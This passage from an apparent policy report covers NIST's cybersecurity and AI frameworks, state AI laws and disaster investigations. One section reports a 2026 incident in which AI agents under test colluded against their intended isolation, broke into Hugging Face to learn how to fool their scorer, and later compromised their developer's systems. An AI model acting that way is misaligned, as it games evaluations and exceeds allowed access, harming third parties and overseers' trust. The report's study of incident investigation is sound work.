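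NIST must consult the NSA but does not have to follow its advice. The agencies' 1989 memorandum came closer to requiring that, because it let either agency take a disagreement as far as the President and barred NIST from acting until the disagreement was resolved. The 2010 version dropped this procedure but kept a joint working group that reviews security techniques before NIST publishes them.

NIST's promises still have some force, because cryptographers can quote them when NIST falls short. But outsiders can only do this if they learn of the failure, and Bernstein had to sue to find out more about the NSA's part in the post-quantum project.

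### The AI center and the security agencies

The AI center also uses expertise from agencies that have their own interests. In November 2024, it set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with members from the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Since June 2025, one of its six official tasks has been to develop and run evaluations with such agencies, including the intelligence community.

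There is a strong case for this. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work requires knowing how to build one, and the government classifies most of that knowledge. The Energy Department's laboratories employ people who have it. Without them, the center might flag useless instructions or overlook a short answer that solved a hard problem. The NSA's advice has also improved NIST's work. The agency strengthened the tables in DES, and in the 1990s it had NIST correct a flaw in a hash function before outsiders had published an attack on it.

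The danger depends on whether the agency's interests match the public's. The Energy Department works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to hide what a model can do. Cybersecurity is more like Dual_EC. A model that finds software flaws threatens everyone who uses the software, but the NSA can use the same flaws for spying if nobody repairs them. If NSA staff help write the tests or influence what the center tells developers, the center needs to be able to spot bad advice.

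Gjøsteen, Shumow and Ferguson found the faults in Dual_EC because NIST had published the algorithm. Nobody outside government could find the faults in a classified test of an AI model the same way, especially if the center published no report on the result. A flawed test does less lasting damage than a flawed algorithm in one respect, since the center can replace it without waiting for thousands of companies to update their products.

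The center could reduce its dependence on the agencies without matching their knowledge. It could draw test questions at random from a larger set that an agency supplies, ask a second agency or academics with security clearances to grade the same answers, and name the agency behind each test. It would still need a few specialists of its own to judge the replies. If an agency refused these checks, the center could leave that test out of its conclusions, as NIST could have left Dual_EC out of a standard that had three other generators.

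## Voluntary frameworks and how others make them binding

NIST gives companies much of its advice on managing risk in voluntary frameworks, which are published sets of recommended practices. The best known is the 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, and the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has a similar design. Governments, customers and insurers have since attached consequences to both, often after adding details that NIST had left out.

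### How NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework

A bill on the security of critical infrastructure failed in the Senate in 2012. On 12 February 2013 President Obama instead ordered NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework within a year. Chemical Facility Security News (2013), a blog, called the schedule very aggressive for an agency without regulatory experience and predicted that the result would have "quasi-regulatory components" whatever its official status.

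NIST began by asking companies how they already managed cybersecurity risk and which standards they used. NIST's *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2013) reports that the answers ranged from a few sentences to more than 100 pages, and NIST posted them all online. It then held workshops around the country. About 300 people attended the one in San Diego in July, according to WeLiveSecurity's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework rolls on amid murmurs of regulation* (2013), an account from a security company that took part.

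NIST published a preliminary version of the Cybersecurity Framework in October 2013 and received 202 submissions containing nearly 2,500 comments. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) shows that many commenters objected to the draft's separate method for protecting privacy and civil liberties, saying it didn't reflect what companies had agreed to do. NIST replaced it with an alternative that had started as a submission from the law firm Hogan Lovells. Many commenters also wanted the word "voluntary" repeated throughout. They couldn't agree on what it meant to "adopt" the framework, which has made adoption hard to count since.

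NIST published version 1.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework on 12 February 2014. It planned to act as convener only until a private organization could take over, but it still runs the framework. Before the last major revision, NIST received more than 4,000 recommendations, although most commenters wanted to keep the framework flexible, simple and voluntary (NIST, 2022). That revision, version 2.0, came out in February 2024. It dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title and added a section on governance.

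### A dental clinic uses the framework

The framework consists mainly of a list of 106 desirable outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organization can list the outcomes it achieves now in a "current profile" and those it wants in a "target profile", then compare the two to see what it still has to do (NIST, 2024).

Suppose a dental clinic in Ohio with twelve employees tries this. A small part of its profiles might look like this:

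| Function | Outcome | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Someone is responsible for security | Nobody | The office manager |
| Identify | The clinic knows what devices it has | An old list | A full list, checked quarterly |
| Protect | Only the right people can log in | One shared password | Separate accounts, plus a code sent to a phone |
| Detect | Someone notices an intrusion | Nobody looks | An IT contractor gets alerts |
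| Respond | Staff know what to do in an attack | No plan | One page with steps and phone numbers |
| Recover | The clinic can restore its records | Untested backups | A trial restoration twice a year |

The framework also has four tiers that describe how rigorously an organization manages risk. The clinic starts at Tier 1, "partial", because it deals with problems as they come up. If it wrote its practices into a policy and reviewed them regularly, it would be around Tier 3, "repeatable".

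The clinic's owner chooses the target and judges whether the clinic has reached it. An owner content with the shared password could leave it in the target profile and still be using the framework. NIST describes the outcomes as something to aspire to, with no prescribed way of achieving them.

### Orders and contracts

The President can bind federal agencies directly. In May 2017 President Trump ordered every agency head to use the Cybersecurity Framework, or any successor, and to report on the agency's risks within 90 days. Agencies already had to follow FIPS, so the order mostly changed how they organized and reported their work.

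Defense contracts go much further, but they rely on a different NIST document, Special Publication 800-171. It contains requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and NIST wrote it for agencies to put into contracts. The version the Defense Department uses has 110 requirements, such as a second proof of identity, along with a password, for network access. For years contractors assessed themselves. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score for almost a year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claim that it had billed falsely.

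The department has since created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment, and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. An assessor can check whether an account requires a second proof of identity. Checking whether a company has reached a goal it chose itself would be much less useful to the department.

### Legal protection, regulators, insurers and courts

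Those orders and contracts don't affect the dental clinic, but the framework may matter in four other ways if thieves steal its patients' records.

A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defense against claims that poor security caused a breach if its written security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The program only has to suit the business's size and resources, so a small clinic's doesn't have to match a hospital's. When NIST revises its framework, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. Several other states, including Utah and Connecticut, have passed laws offering some protection of this kind.

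Since January 2021, Congress has required the federal health department, when it considers fining an organization such as a clinic, to take into account whether the organization had recognized security practices in place for the previous 12 months. Congress named NIST's cybersecurity work as one source of those practices. The department can reduce a fine if the practices were in place, but it can't increase one because they were missing.

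The clinic's insurer might refuse to pay. Insurers tend to ask about particular precautions and treat the answers as part of the contract. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it required a second proof of identity, but it did so only for its firewall. It agreed to give up the policy.

Finally, a court might find the clinic negligent for not taking a precaution that no law specifically required. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs didn't carry them either. A lawyer suing the clinic can use NIST's framework as a list of precautions that a careful business would consider, and the clinic can use the framework to show that it considered them.

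Under most of these routes, the clinic is rewarded for using the framework but not forced to use it, and someone other than the owner judges whether it did enough.

### Adoption and breaches

The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organizations used the Cybersecurity Framework in 2015, and predicted that 50% would by 2020. A 2016 survey of more than 300 American security professionals for the software company Tenable put the share at 29%. NIST has reported more than two million downloads, but downloads show only interest in the framework.

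In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies had determined the extent of the framework's adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Adoption is hard to measure partly because it has no agreed definition, so a bank that rebuilt its defenses around the framework and a shop that filled in one profile can both say they use it.

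Evidence that adoption prevents breaches is weaker still. For a 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office interviewed 12 organizations that used the framework, which described benefits such as better identification of risks. But organizations that volunteer for interviews are likely to be satisfied users, and the agencies had no figures for improvements across whole sectors. Simply comparing breach rates would also mislead. Companies that attract more attackers have more reason to adopt the framework, and companies that monitor their networks well discover breaches that others miss. Both effects would make the framework look less effective than it is. Adopters may also have larger security budgets, which would make the framework look more effective.

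A randomized trial would solve these problems but would have to be large. If 10% of similar companies have a serious breach each year and the framework cut that to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The evidence for specific precautions is better. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. It found the strongest link for "hardening", or automatically applying secure settings to computers. Companies that did this were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. The British government reports that organizations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five technical controls, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organizations are more likely to take these steps, so the true effects are probably smaller. But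 researchers can tell who took them, which makes the claims easier to test.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for an AI framework in a 2020 law. NIST developed it much as it had the earlier one, through a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts, and published it in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes itself as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so it is meant to work for both a chatbot and a program that screens loan applications.

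The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. If the dental clinic bought software that looks for cavities in X-rays, it would map the situation by working out which patients the software would affect and how. It would measure how often the software missed a cavity, and manage the risk by having a dentist check each image. Governing would include deciding who could stop using the software if it performed badly. The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, transparency and fairness, but it doesn't set a maximum share of missed cavities.

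In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. It covers 12 risks, including false statements and assistance with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. On 7 April 2026 NIST announced another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, which is so far a concept note (NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*).

### State AI laws that cite NIST

Colorado went furthest in using the AI framework. Its AI Act of 2024 required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management program, and made NIST's framework one of the standards for judging that program. A company that followed the framework and corrected its own violations also had a legal defense.

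None of this took effect. Lawmakers had delayed the act until 30 June 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Businesses had criticized the broad duties to manage risk and assess impacts, and the new law focuses instead on disclosure and consumer rights, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

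The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* doesn't mention NIST. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses AI to reject someone for a job or an apartment must explain within 30 days what role the software played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide if commercially reasonable. These duties are easier to check than a duty to manage risk well, but businesses have objected to them too. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several draft rules were "operationally infeasible" and asked for at least a year to prepare once the final rules were out.

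The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, refers to NIST. It bans several uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging suicide or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Only the attorney general can sue under it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with up to $40,000 a day for continuing violations.

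A company has a defense if it finds the violation itself in certain ways, one of which involves substantially complying with "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. DLA Piper (2025) presents this compliance alone as a safe harbor. But the sentence in the act is badly written and ends with "an internal review process", which could mean that the company must also have discovered the violation through such a review. On either reading, the defense is probably worth less than it seems, because most of the bans cover only intentional acts, and a company that meant no harm has usually not broken them.

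A narrower Montana law, passed in 2025, requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy and to consider NIST's framework or a similar standard when they do.

More state rules may follow. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to. In July the administration made a proposal aimed at such laws, which specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

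### The instruction to revise the AI framework

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, instructed NIST to revise the AI framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In March 2026 NIST (2026) included the revision among the tasks it presented to its Visiting Committee. In August its website still offered the 2023 text, with a note that a revised version was in progress. At the end of September, after the switch to "super intelligence", NIST's general AI page still listed the framework under its old name.

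Some of the deletions would be simple. NIST could remove the part of the "govern" function that calls for organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks without touching the rest. Fairness would be harder to remove, because managing harmful bias is one of the framework's qualities of a trustworthy system. Even if NIST changed the wording, a hospital would still need to know if its software missed more tumors in women than in men.

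The generative AI profile has more of the targeted material, since its 12 risks include environmental impacts and threats to the integrity of information. If NIST cut those too, the Texas defense would change without a vote in Texas, because the law follows the most recent version. States that tie their laws to NIST's latest text don't have to keep updating them, but they also give the White House influence over what those laws reward.

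### Whether broad frameworks demand too little

Critics of the Cybersecurity Framework can argue that a document banks, water utilities and software companies all have to accept won't require much of any of them. The history partly supports them. NIST dropped the privacy method because it went beyond common practice, and the Federal Trade Commission told businesses in 2016 that there was no such thing as complying with the framework.

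Broad duties are also hard to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order that LabMD, a medical laboratory, maintain a reasonable security program. The judges objected that the order required the company to overhaul its program but gave very little detail about how to do it.

Defenders reply that the framework was never meant to be a set of rules. It gives a company's engineers and directors common terms for discussing security and links each outcome to more detailed standards. NIST (2024) also publishes a short guide for small businesses with "modest or no cybersecurity plans", for whom even a list of devices is progress. These are good arguments for the framework as a teaching tool, but the framework doesn't help a government that wants to stop a company from taking a particular risk, because the company can accept that risk in its target profile.

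### Whether binding rules end the candor

Companies may have helped NIST because it couldn't punish them, and they may share less once others use the results against them. Because of this concern, Congress barred regulators from using information that companies share with NIST for its critical infrastructure work.

The 2013 commenters were clearly anxious about regulation. By 2022, a presidential order, several state laws and the change to health penalties had given the framework legal effect, and companies still sent NIST thousands of recommendations. So legal effect hasn't ended participation, but it may have changed what participants want, since a company whose legal defense depends on the framework has a reason to keep it easy to satisfy.

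NIST also needed little secret information for this work. It posted the comments online, so companies gave their views on good practice but disclosed few of their own weaknesses. It has had no trouble gathering such views on AI either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a meeting in May on how to handle AI failures and attacks. An AI institute that tests unreleased models needs companies to reveal much more, including failures that rivals, regulators and plaintiffs would like to know about. The Cybersecurity Framework is only weak evidence that companies would keep revealing such information if the findings could lead to penalties.

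### The thresholds a frontier developer needs

A company about to release a powerful model has to decide which test results should stop the release. NIST's generative AI profile advises developers to set minimum thresholds and use them in "go/no-go" decisions, but lets developers choose the thresholds. That is reasonable in a document that also has to suit a shop with a customer service chatbot, but for a frontier developer, most of the difficulty is in choosing the thresholds.

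Developers' own thresholds are more specific but still leave room for judgment. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to decide how much help counted as significant.

Suppose a developer replaced that word with a number, and promised to hold back any model that raised volunteers' success at a difficult laboratory procedure by 15 percentage points or more. In the earlier example of an uplift study, 50 volunteers with a model beat 50 without it by 20 points, plus or minus 19. That result wouldn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Reducing the uncertainty to plus or minus 5 points would take about 740 people in each group. The developer would also have to decide in advance what to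 do with an unclear result, and whether success at this procedure is good evidence of the ability to build a weapon.

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It links them to the Cybersecurity Framework and defines a "control incident" as, roughly, one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's controls. The practices include monitoring agents, checking that the monitors work, and verifying containment before letting an agent resume. They are much closer to a frontier developer's daily problems than the AI framework is, but they cover incidents, not the decision to release a model.

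Thresholds could gain force in the same ways that cybersecurity guidance did. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks and to describe how they incorporate national standards. The state can penalize a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a threshold the AI center suggested would become enforceable once a company adopted it. The companies that agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord of September 2026 will need something specific for the auditors to check. Federal agencies could also write thresholds into their contracts for AI models, as the Defense Department did with NIST's 110 security requirements.

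## Investigating disasters without assigning blame

When a building failure kills many people, NIST can require unwilling people to hand over evidence, a power it lacks in almost all its other work. Congress granted this power in 2002, after engineers had tried to investigate the World Trade Center collapse without it.

### The first World Trade Center inquiry

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the American Society of Civil Engineers assembled a small team, mostly volunteers, to find out why the World Trade Center buildings had collapsed. The team had about $1 million and no legal powers. It couldn't get onto the site until October, and it didn't get the towers' drawings until January because the people who held them feared lawsuits.

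Meanwhile, New York was selling the steel for scrap, and the team had no authority to stop the sales. Volunteer engineers went through scrapyards in New Jersey and set aside pieces that looked important, but mills melted down most of the rest. In May 2002 the team reported that it couldn't determine the exact sequence of events that brought down either tower, and it recommended further study.

### What the 2002 act allows

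U.S. Congress' *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) lets NIST's director send in a team when a building failure has killed a substantial number of people or could well have done so. The director should do this within 48 hours if practicable, and the team must include at least one NIST employee and some outside experts. It has these powers:

- Members can enter the site and any other property that holds parts of the building.
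- They can inspect any related record, including design, construction and maintenance records.
- They can test parts of the building and move them elsewhere.
- On the team's behalf, the director can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena people and evidence from anywhere in the country. If someone refuses, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

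The team's investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, unless a crime is suspected or the National Transportation Safety Board is conducting a related investigation. According to the U.S. Code, Congress gave the team priority over civil suits as well in 2022.

The team's job is to establish the "likely technical cause or causes" of the failure. The outside committee that advises NIST on these investigations, NCSTAC (2025), reads the law as prohibiting any finding about who was responsible. A related statute bars people from using any part of a team's report in a suit for damages. The act also does not authorize NIST to require anyone to adopt a building standard or code, so NIST can only promote the recommendations and tell Congress each year how far others have carried them out.

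These limits, like those on NIST's cybersecurity work, are usually justified as a way to encourage candor. But the protection is weaker than it looks because it covers only the report, not the evidence behind it. Someone suing a building's owner can demand the same maintenance records and question the same engineer. After the report is published, the public can request most of what the team collected, apart from trade secrets and other protected information. NIST therefore still needs its subpoena power for witnesses who have something to lose.

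### The World Trade Center investigation

NIST began its own investigation in August 2002 with a $16 million budget. Congress applied the new act to this work, but the act came too late to save the steel. NIST had 236 pieces, most of which the volunteers had rescued from the scrapyards. It also collected about 7,000 photographs and about as many video clips, and interviewed more than 1,000 people.

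Few of the steel pieces showed signs of great heat, so NIST estimated the temperatures by computer. It built four models and fed the results of each into the next. The first simulated the planes hitting the towers, the second the spread of the fires, the third the heating of the steel, and the fourth how the weakened structure responded. NIST concluded that the planes cut columns and knocked off fireproofing, and that the fires then made the floors sag. The sagging floors pulled the outer columns inward until the columns buckled. With the fireproofing in place, the towers would probably have stayed up.

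NIST ran the models under several assumptions and favored the assumptions whose results best matched the photographs. That is reasonable when nobody can repeat the event, but a match obtained this way is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The models also stopped at the point where each tower began to fall.

The final report on the towers came out in October 2005, with 30 recommendations and about 10,000 pages of supporting material. A report on a third building, 7 World Trade Center, followed in November 2008 and added one more recommendation. A high school physics teacher had pointed out that the draft omitted about two seconds of free fall. NIST corrected this but still concluded that fire had caused the collapse.

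NIST took its recommendations to the International Code Council, a private organization whose model codes most states and cities adopt in some form. The 2009 editions contained 23 changes based on the recommendations, and the 2012 editions brought the total to about 40. One recommendation can lead to several changes, so this doesn't mean that all 31 recommendations were adopted. The changes include an extra stairway in very tall buildings, elevators for firefighters and glowing markings on escape routes. Building owners opposed the extra stairway because it takes up floor space, and so did the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. The council kept the requirement but let owners install evacuation elevators instead.

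### Four later disasters

NIST has used the act sparingly since then:

| Disaster | Date | Final report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station nightclub fire, Rhode Island | February 2003 | June 2005 | 2 years 4 months |
| Tornado in Joplin, Missouri | May 2011 | March 2014 | 2 years 10 months |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico | September 2017 | Pending in late September 2026 | More than 9 years |
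| Champlain Towers South, Florida | June 2021 | Pending in late September 2026 | More than 5 years |

At the Station nightclub, fireworks during a concert set fire to foam on the walls, and 100 people died. NIST rebuilt part of the club and burned it with and without sprinklers. The room became deadly in about 90 seconds without sprinklers, but with them people could have survived long enough to get out. A private body that writes fire codes started requiring sprinklers in most nightclubs in 2003, without waiting for NIST. The Rhode Island courts decided who was to blame, and convicted the band's manager and the club's owners of manslaughter.

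After the Joplin tornado, NIST developed maps of tornado risk. According to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, engineers added the maps to the 2022 edition of their main standard on building loads, which requires designers of certain types of building to allow for tornadoes. That edition came out 11 years after the storm. The Hurricane Maria investigation is much broader, covering wind, hospitals, shelters, emergency warnings and the causes of deaths. As of 2025, NIST planned to release draft reports for public comment in 2026 and final versions later.

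Half of Champlain Towers South, a 12-story condominium building, collapsed in the middle of the night and killed 98 people. NIST (2026) released its technical findings in June, after examining two dozen possible causes. It concluded that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck had failed about three weeks before the collapse, which overloaded the connections around them. The building had been too weak from the start, mainly because its design fell far short of the codes of the day and its builders did not fully follow the design. Extra loads and corrosion weakened it further. NIST has yet to publish its recommendations for codes and practices.

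These findings are about as close as NIST can get to assigning blame. NIST doesn't name the designers or builders in them, but anyone can look up who they were.

### Whether five years is too long

Members of the public have told NCSTAC they are frustrated with how long the Champlain investigation has taken. NIST projected that it would finish both open investigations in 2026, but its agenda for late September, *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee (NCSTAC) Meeting* (2026), still listed both for review. NTSB (2026) aims to complete its investigation of the UPS Flight 2976 crash within 12 to 18 months.

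The delay has had consequences. Florida required inspections of older condominium buildings in 2022, four years before NIST explained the collapse. An inspector looking for decay could easily miss a building whose main problem was its original design. A judge also approved a settlement of more than $1 billion while NIST was still working (Carrier Management, 2025). The companies that paid included developers of the tower next door, whom the plaintiffs accused of damaging the building with construction vibrations. NIST has since ruled out vibrations as a cause.

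NCSTAC attributes the delay to the pandemic, the search for survivors, the huge amount of debris and the need to build and test replicas of parts of the building. The team had no drawings of the building as built, and it did not take custody of the debris from the Miami-Dade police until January 2022, seven months after the collapse, according to ENR's *NIST Transfers Champlain Towers Collapse Evidence to Local Police*. Problems with interviews, public records, staff and testing later added another six or seven months. Unlike the NTSB, which has permanent crash investigators and usually flight recorders, NIST has to assemble each team largely from scratch, and for Champlain it awarded more than 35 contracts and other work orders.

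NIST has also published preliminary findings during its investigations. A contributor to a civil engineers' forum complained about the wait in *NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse* (2026), but acknowledged that NIST had signaled many of the issues earlier.

These explanations are fair for Champlain, where a wrong answer could have misdirected repairs to thousands of buildings. Nine years is harder to defend for Maria, even though NIST had to work through earthquakes, the pandemic and two more storms. Puerto Rico has had to rebuild without the final recommendations. The NTSB issues urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, and the 2002 act does not prohibit NIST from doing the same.

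Long investigations also leave less money and staff for new ones. NIST scored 14 disasters in fiscal year 2025 to decide which to look into, and sent a team only to the Los Angeles wildfires. It then decided against a full investigation because it lacked the resources.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI industry had an incident to investigate in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and the agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in while it was happening.

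OpenAI led the main inquiry itself, with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

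Nobody had a legal right to investigate in the way NIST can investigate a collapsed building. The table compares METR's terms with what a team could have had if Congress had extended the 2002 act to AI:

| | METR's terms | Powers like those in the 2002 act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI's invitation | The director's decision |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits | As long as necessary |
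| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Any that bear on the technical cause |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Any relevant period |
| Records | Those OpenAI chose to supply | Any related record, by subpoena if necessary |
| Main model involved | No access | Inspection and testing |
| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Anyone with evidence, under oath |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | NIST decides, within the laws on trade secrets |

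The scope agreed for METR left out some of the most important questions: how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also left out the agents' later compromise of some of OpenAI's own systems, between 13 and 19 July.

The lack of access to the main model matters as much. At Champlain, engineers built copies of the concrete connections and loaded them until they broke. The equivalent here would be to run the model again in a sealed environment and change one condition at a time, for example by giving it only solvable tasks. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, a later team could still run these tests, whereas investigators can no longer test most of the World Trade Center steel.

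OpenAI gave METR more access than it first offered. It had planned a two-day visit, and METR initially worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and raised the total to about 1,300. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

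Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, praised the team's work but argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent.

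### What legal powers wouldn't fix

The evidence was hard to read, and a subpoena wouldn't have changed that. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Some of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Sol made mistakes in its analysis and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. A public team would need models from several developers and enough people to check the models' work.

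An AI investigation team would also have to be much faster than NIST has been. METR published its report 44 days after the period it studied. A five-year investigation of an AI model would end long after the developer had replaced the model, although the findings could still apply to later models trained in similar ways. The team would do better to publish a first account within weeks and issue recommendations during the investigation.

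Congress would also have to choose a different trigger for investigations. The break-in killed nobody, but an investigation could still help prevent a worse incident. Breaking into a company's computers can be a crime, so under the same rules an AI team might have to let prosecutors investigate first.

### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

METR had proposed a more regular process in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which their agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would run these investigations, or at least review them. This process would be quick to set up, but a company could still decline to take part or limit the questions asked.

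Others want a public body. Around 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. The LessWrong reader who criticized METR's terms suggested that Congress consider requiring companies to submit to investigation when an incident exceeds a set severity.

The US government has tried something similar for cybersecurity. In 2021 President Biden issued an executive order to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had members from government and industry but no subpoena power. In 2024 the board reported that Microsoft, which had cooperated with the investigation, could have prevented a break-in by Chinese hackers. So a board without subpoena power can produce a tough report if the company cooperates. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were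 investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. An AI board that rested only on an executive order could lose its members just as easily.

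## Consortia, cooperative research agreements and the risk of capture

NIST can't compel a company to share its staff, equipment or data, except after a building failure. It usually gets them through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. These agreements give NIST expertise that it couldn't afford to hire. They also give companies a role in work that buyers and regulators may later use to judge them. This creates a risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it works with at the public's expense.

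### What a CRADA allows

In 1986, Congress gave government-run laboratories the power to sign cooperative research and development agreements. According to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), NIST can contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but no money. The partner can contribute all of these as well as money, and may cover NIST's whole cost. NIST can keep the partner's proprietary information, and information the project generates, confidential for up to five years.

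Each side can own what its employees invent, but the partner gets the first option to license NIST's inventions from the project. If a sensor maker lent NIST two engineers and NIST's physicists then improved the sensor, the company could license the improvement before its competitors could.

NIST can choose a CRADA partner without holding a competition, because a CRADA isn't a purchase. NIST does require that the agreement present "no conflict of interest for NIST or its research project staff". That would rule out a NIST scientist who owned shares in the partner, but the wording doesn't cover a partner with a conflict of its own.

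### The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which opened in Maryland in 2012, uses CRADAs to build working examples of secure computer systems. NCCoE's *How We Work* describes the steps. Staff discuss a problem with the companies that have it and publish a draft description for comment. They then announce the kinds of products they need, and vendors apply. Vendors that join help install their commercial products at the center, where engineers make the products work together. Finally, NIST publishes a guide detailed enough for anyone to copy the system.

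NCCoE's template agreement gives partners fewer privileges than an ordinary CRADA. Every partner signs the same text, neither side gives the other proprietary information, and any inventions go into the public domain. NIST doesn't evaluate or endorse the products. A vendor therefore gains little that its competitors can't use, apart from having its product appear in the guide.

In June 2025, after working with 24 companies, the center published 19 examples of "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even those from inside the organization. With that many examples, NIST could hardly have been steering buyers to one vendor. But they all used commercial products, so the project was more helpful to an organization that wanted to buy better security than to one that wanted to simplify its network.

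### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

NIST used the same kind of agreement for AI on a much larger scale. It called for members in November 2023 and received more than 600 letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The Secretary of Commerce announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. The list of first members from NIST (2024) has more than 220 names, which sort roughly as follows:

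| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 115 | OpenAI, Wells Fargo, Deere |
| Other nonprofits and professional societies | About 50 | Electronic Privacy Information Center, METR |
| Universities | About 40 | Princeton, Wichita State |
| Trade associations and similar bodies | About 15 | Bank Policy Institute, Frontier Model Forum |
| Government bodies | 3 | State of Kansas |

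Companies and their associations made up nearly 60% of the members, but they did not all have the same interests. A bank that buys AI models wants different things from the company that sells them, and a seed company such as Beck's Superior Hybrids had little reason to defend OpenAI.

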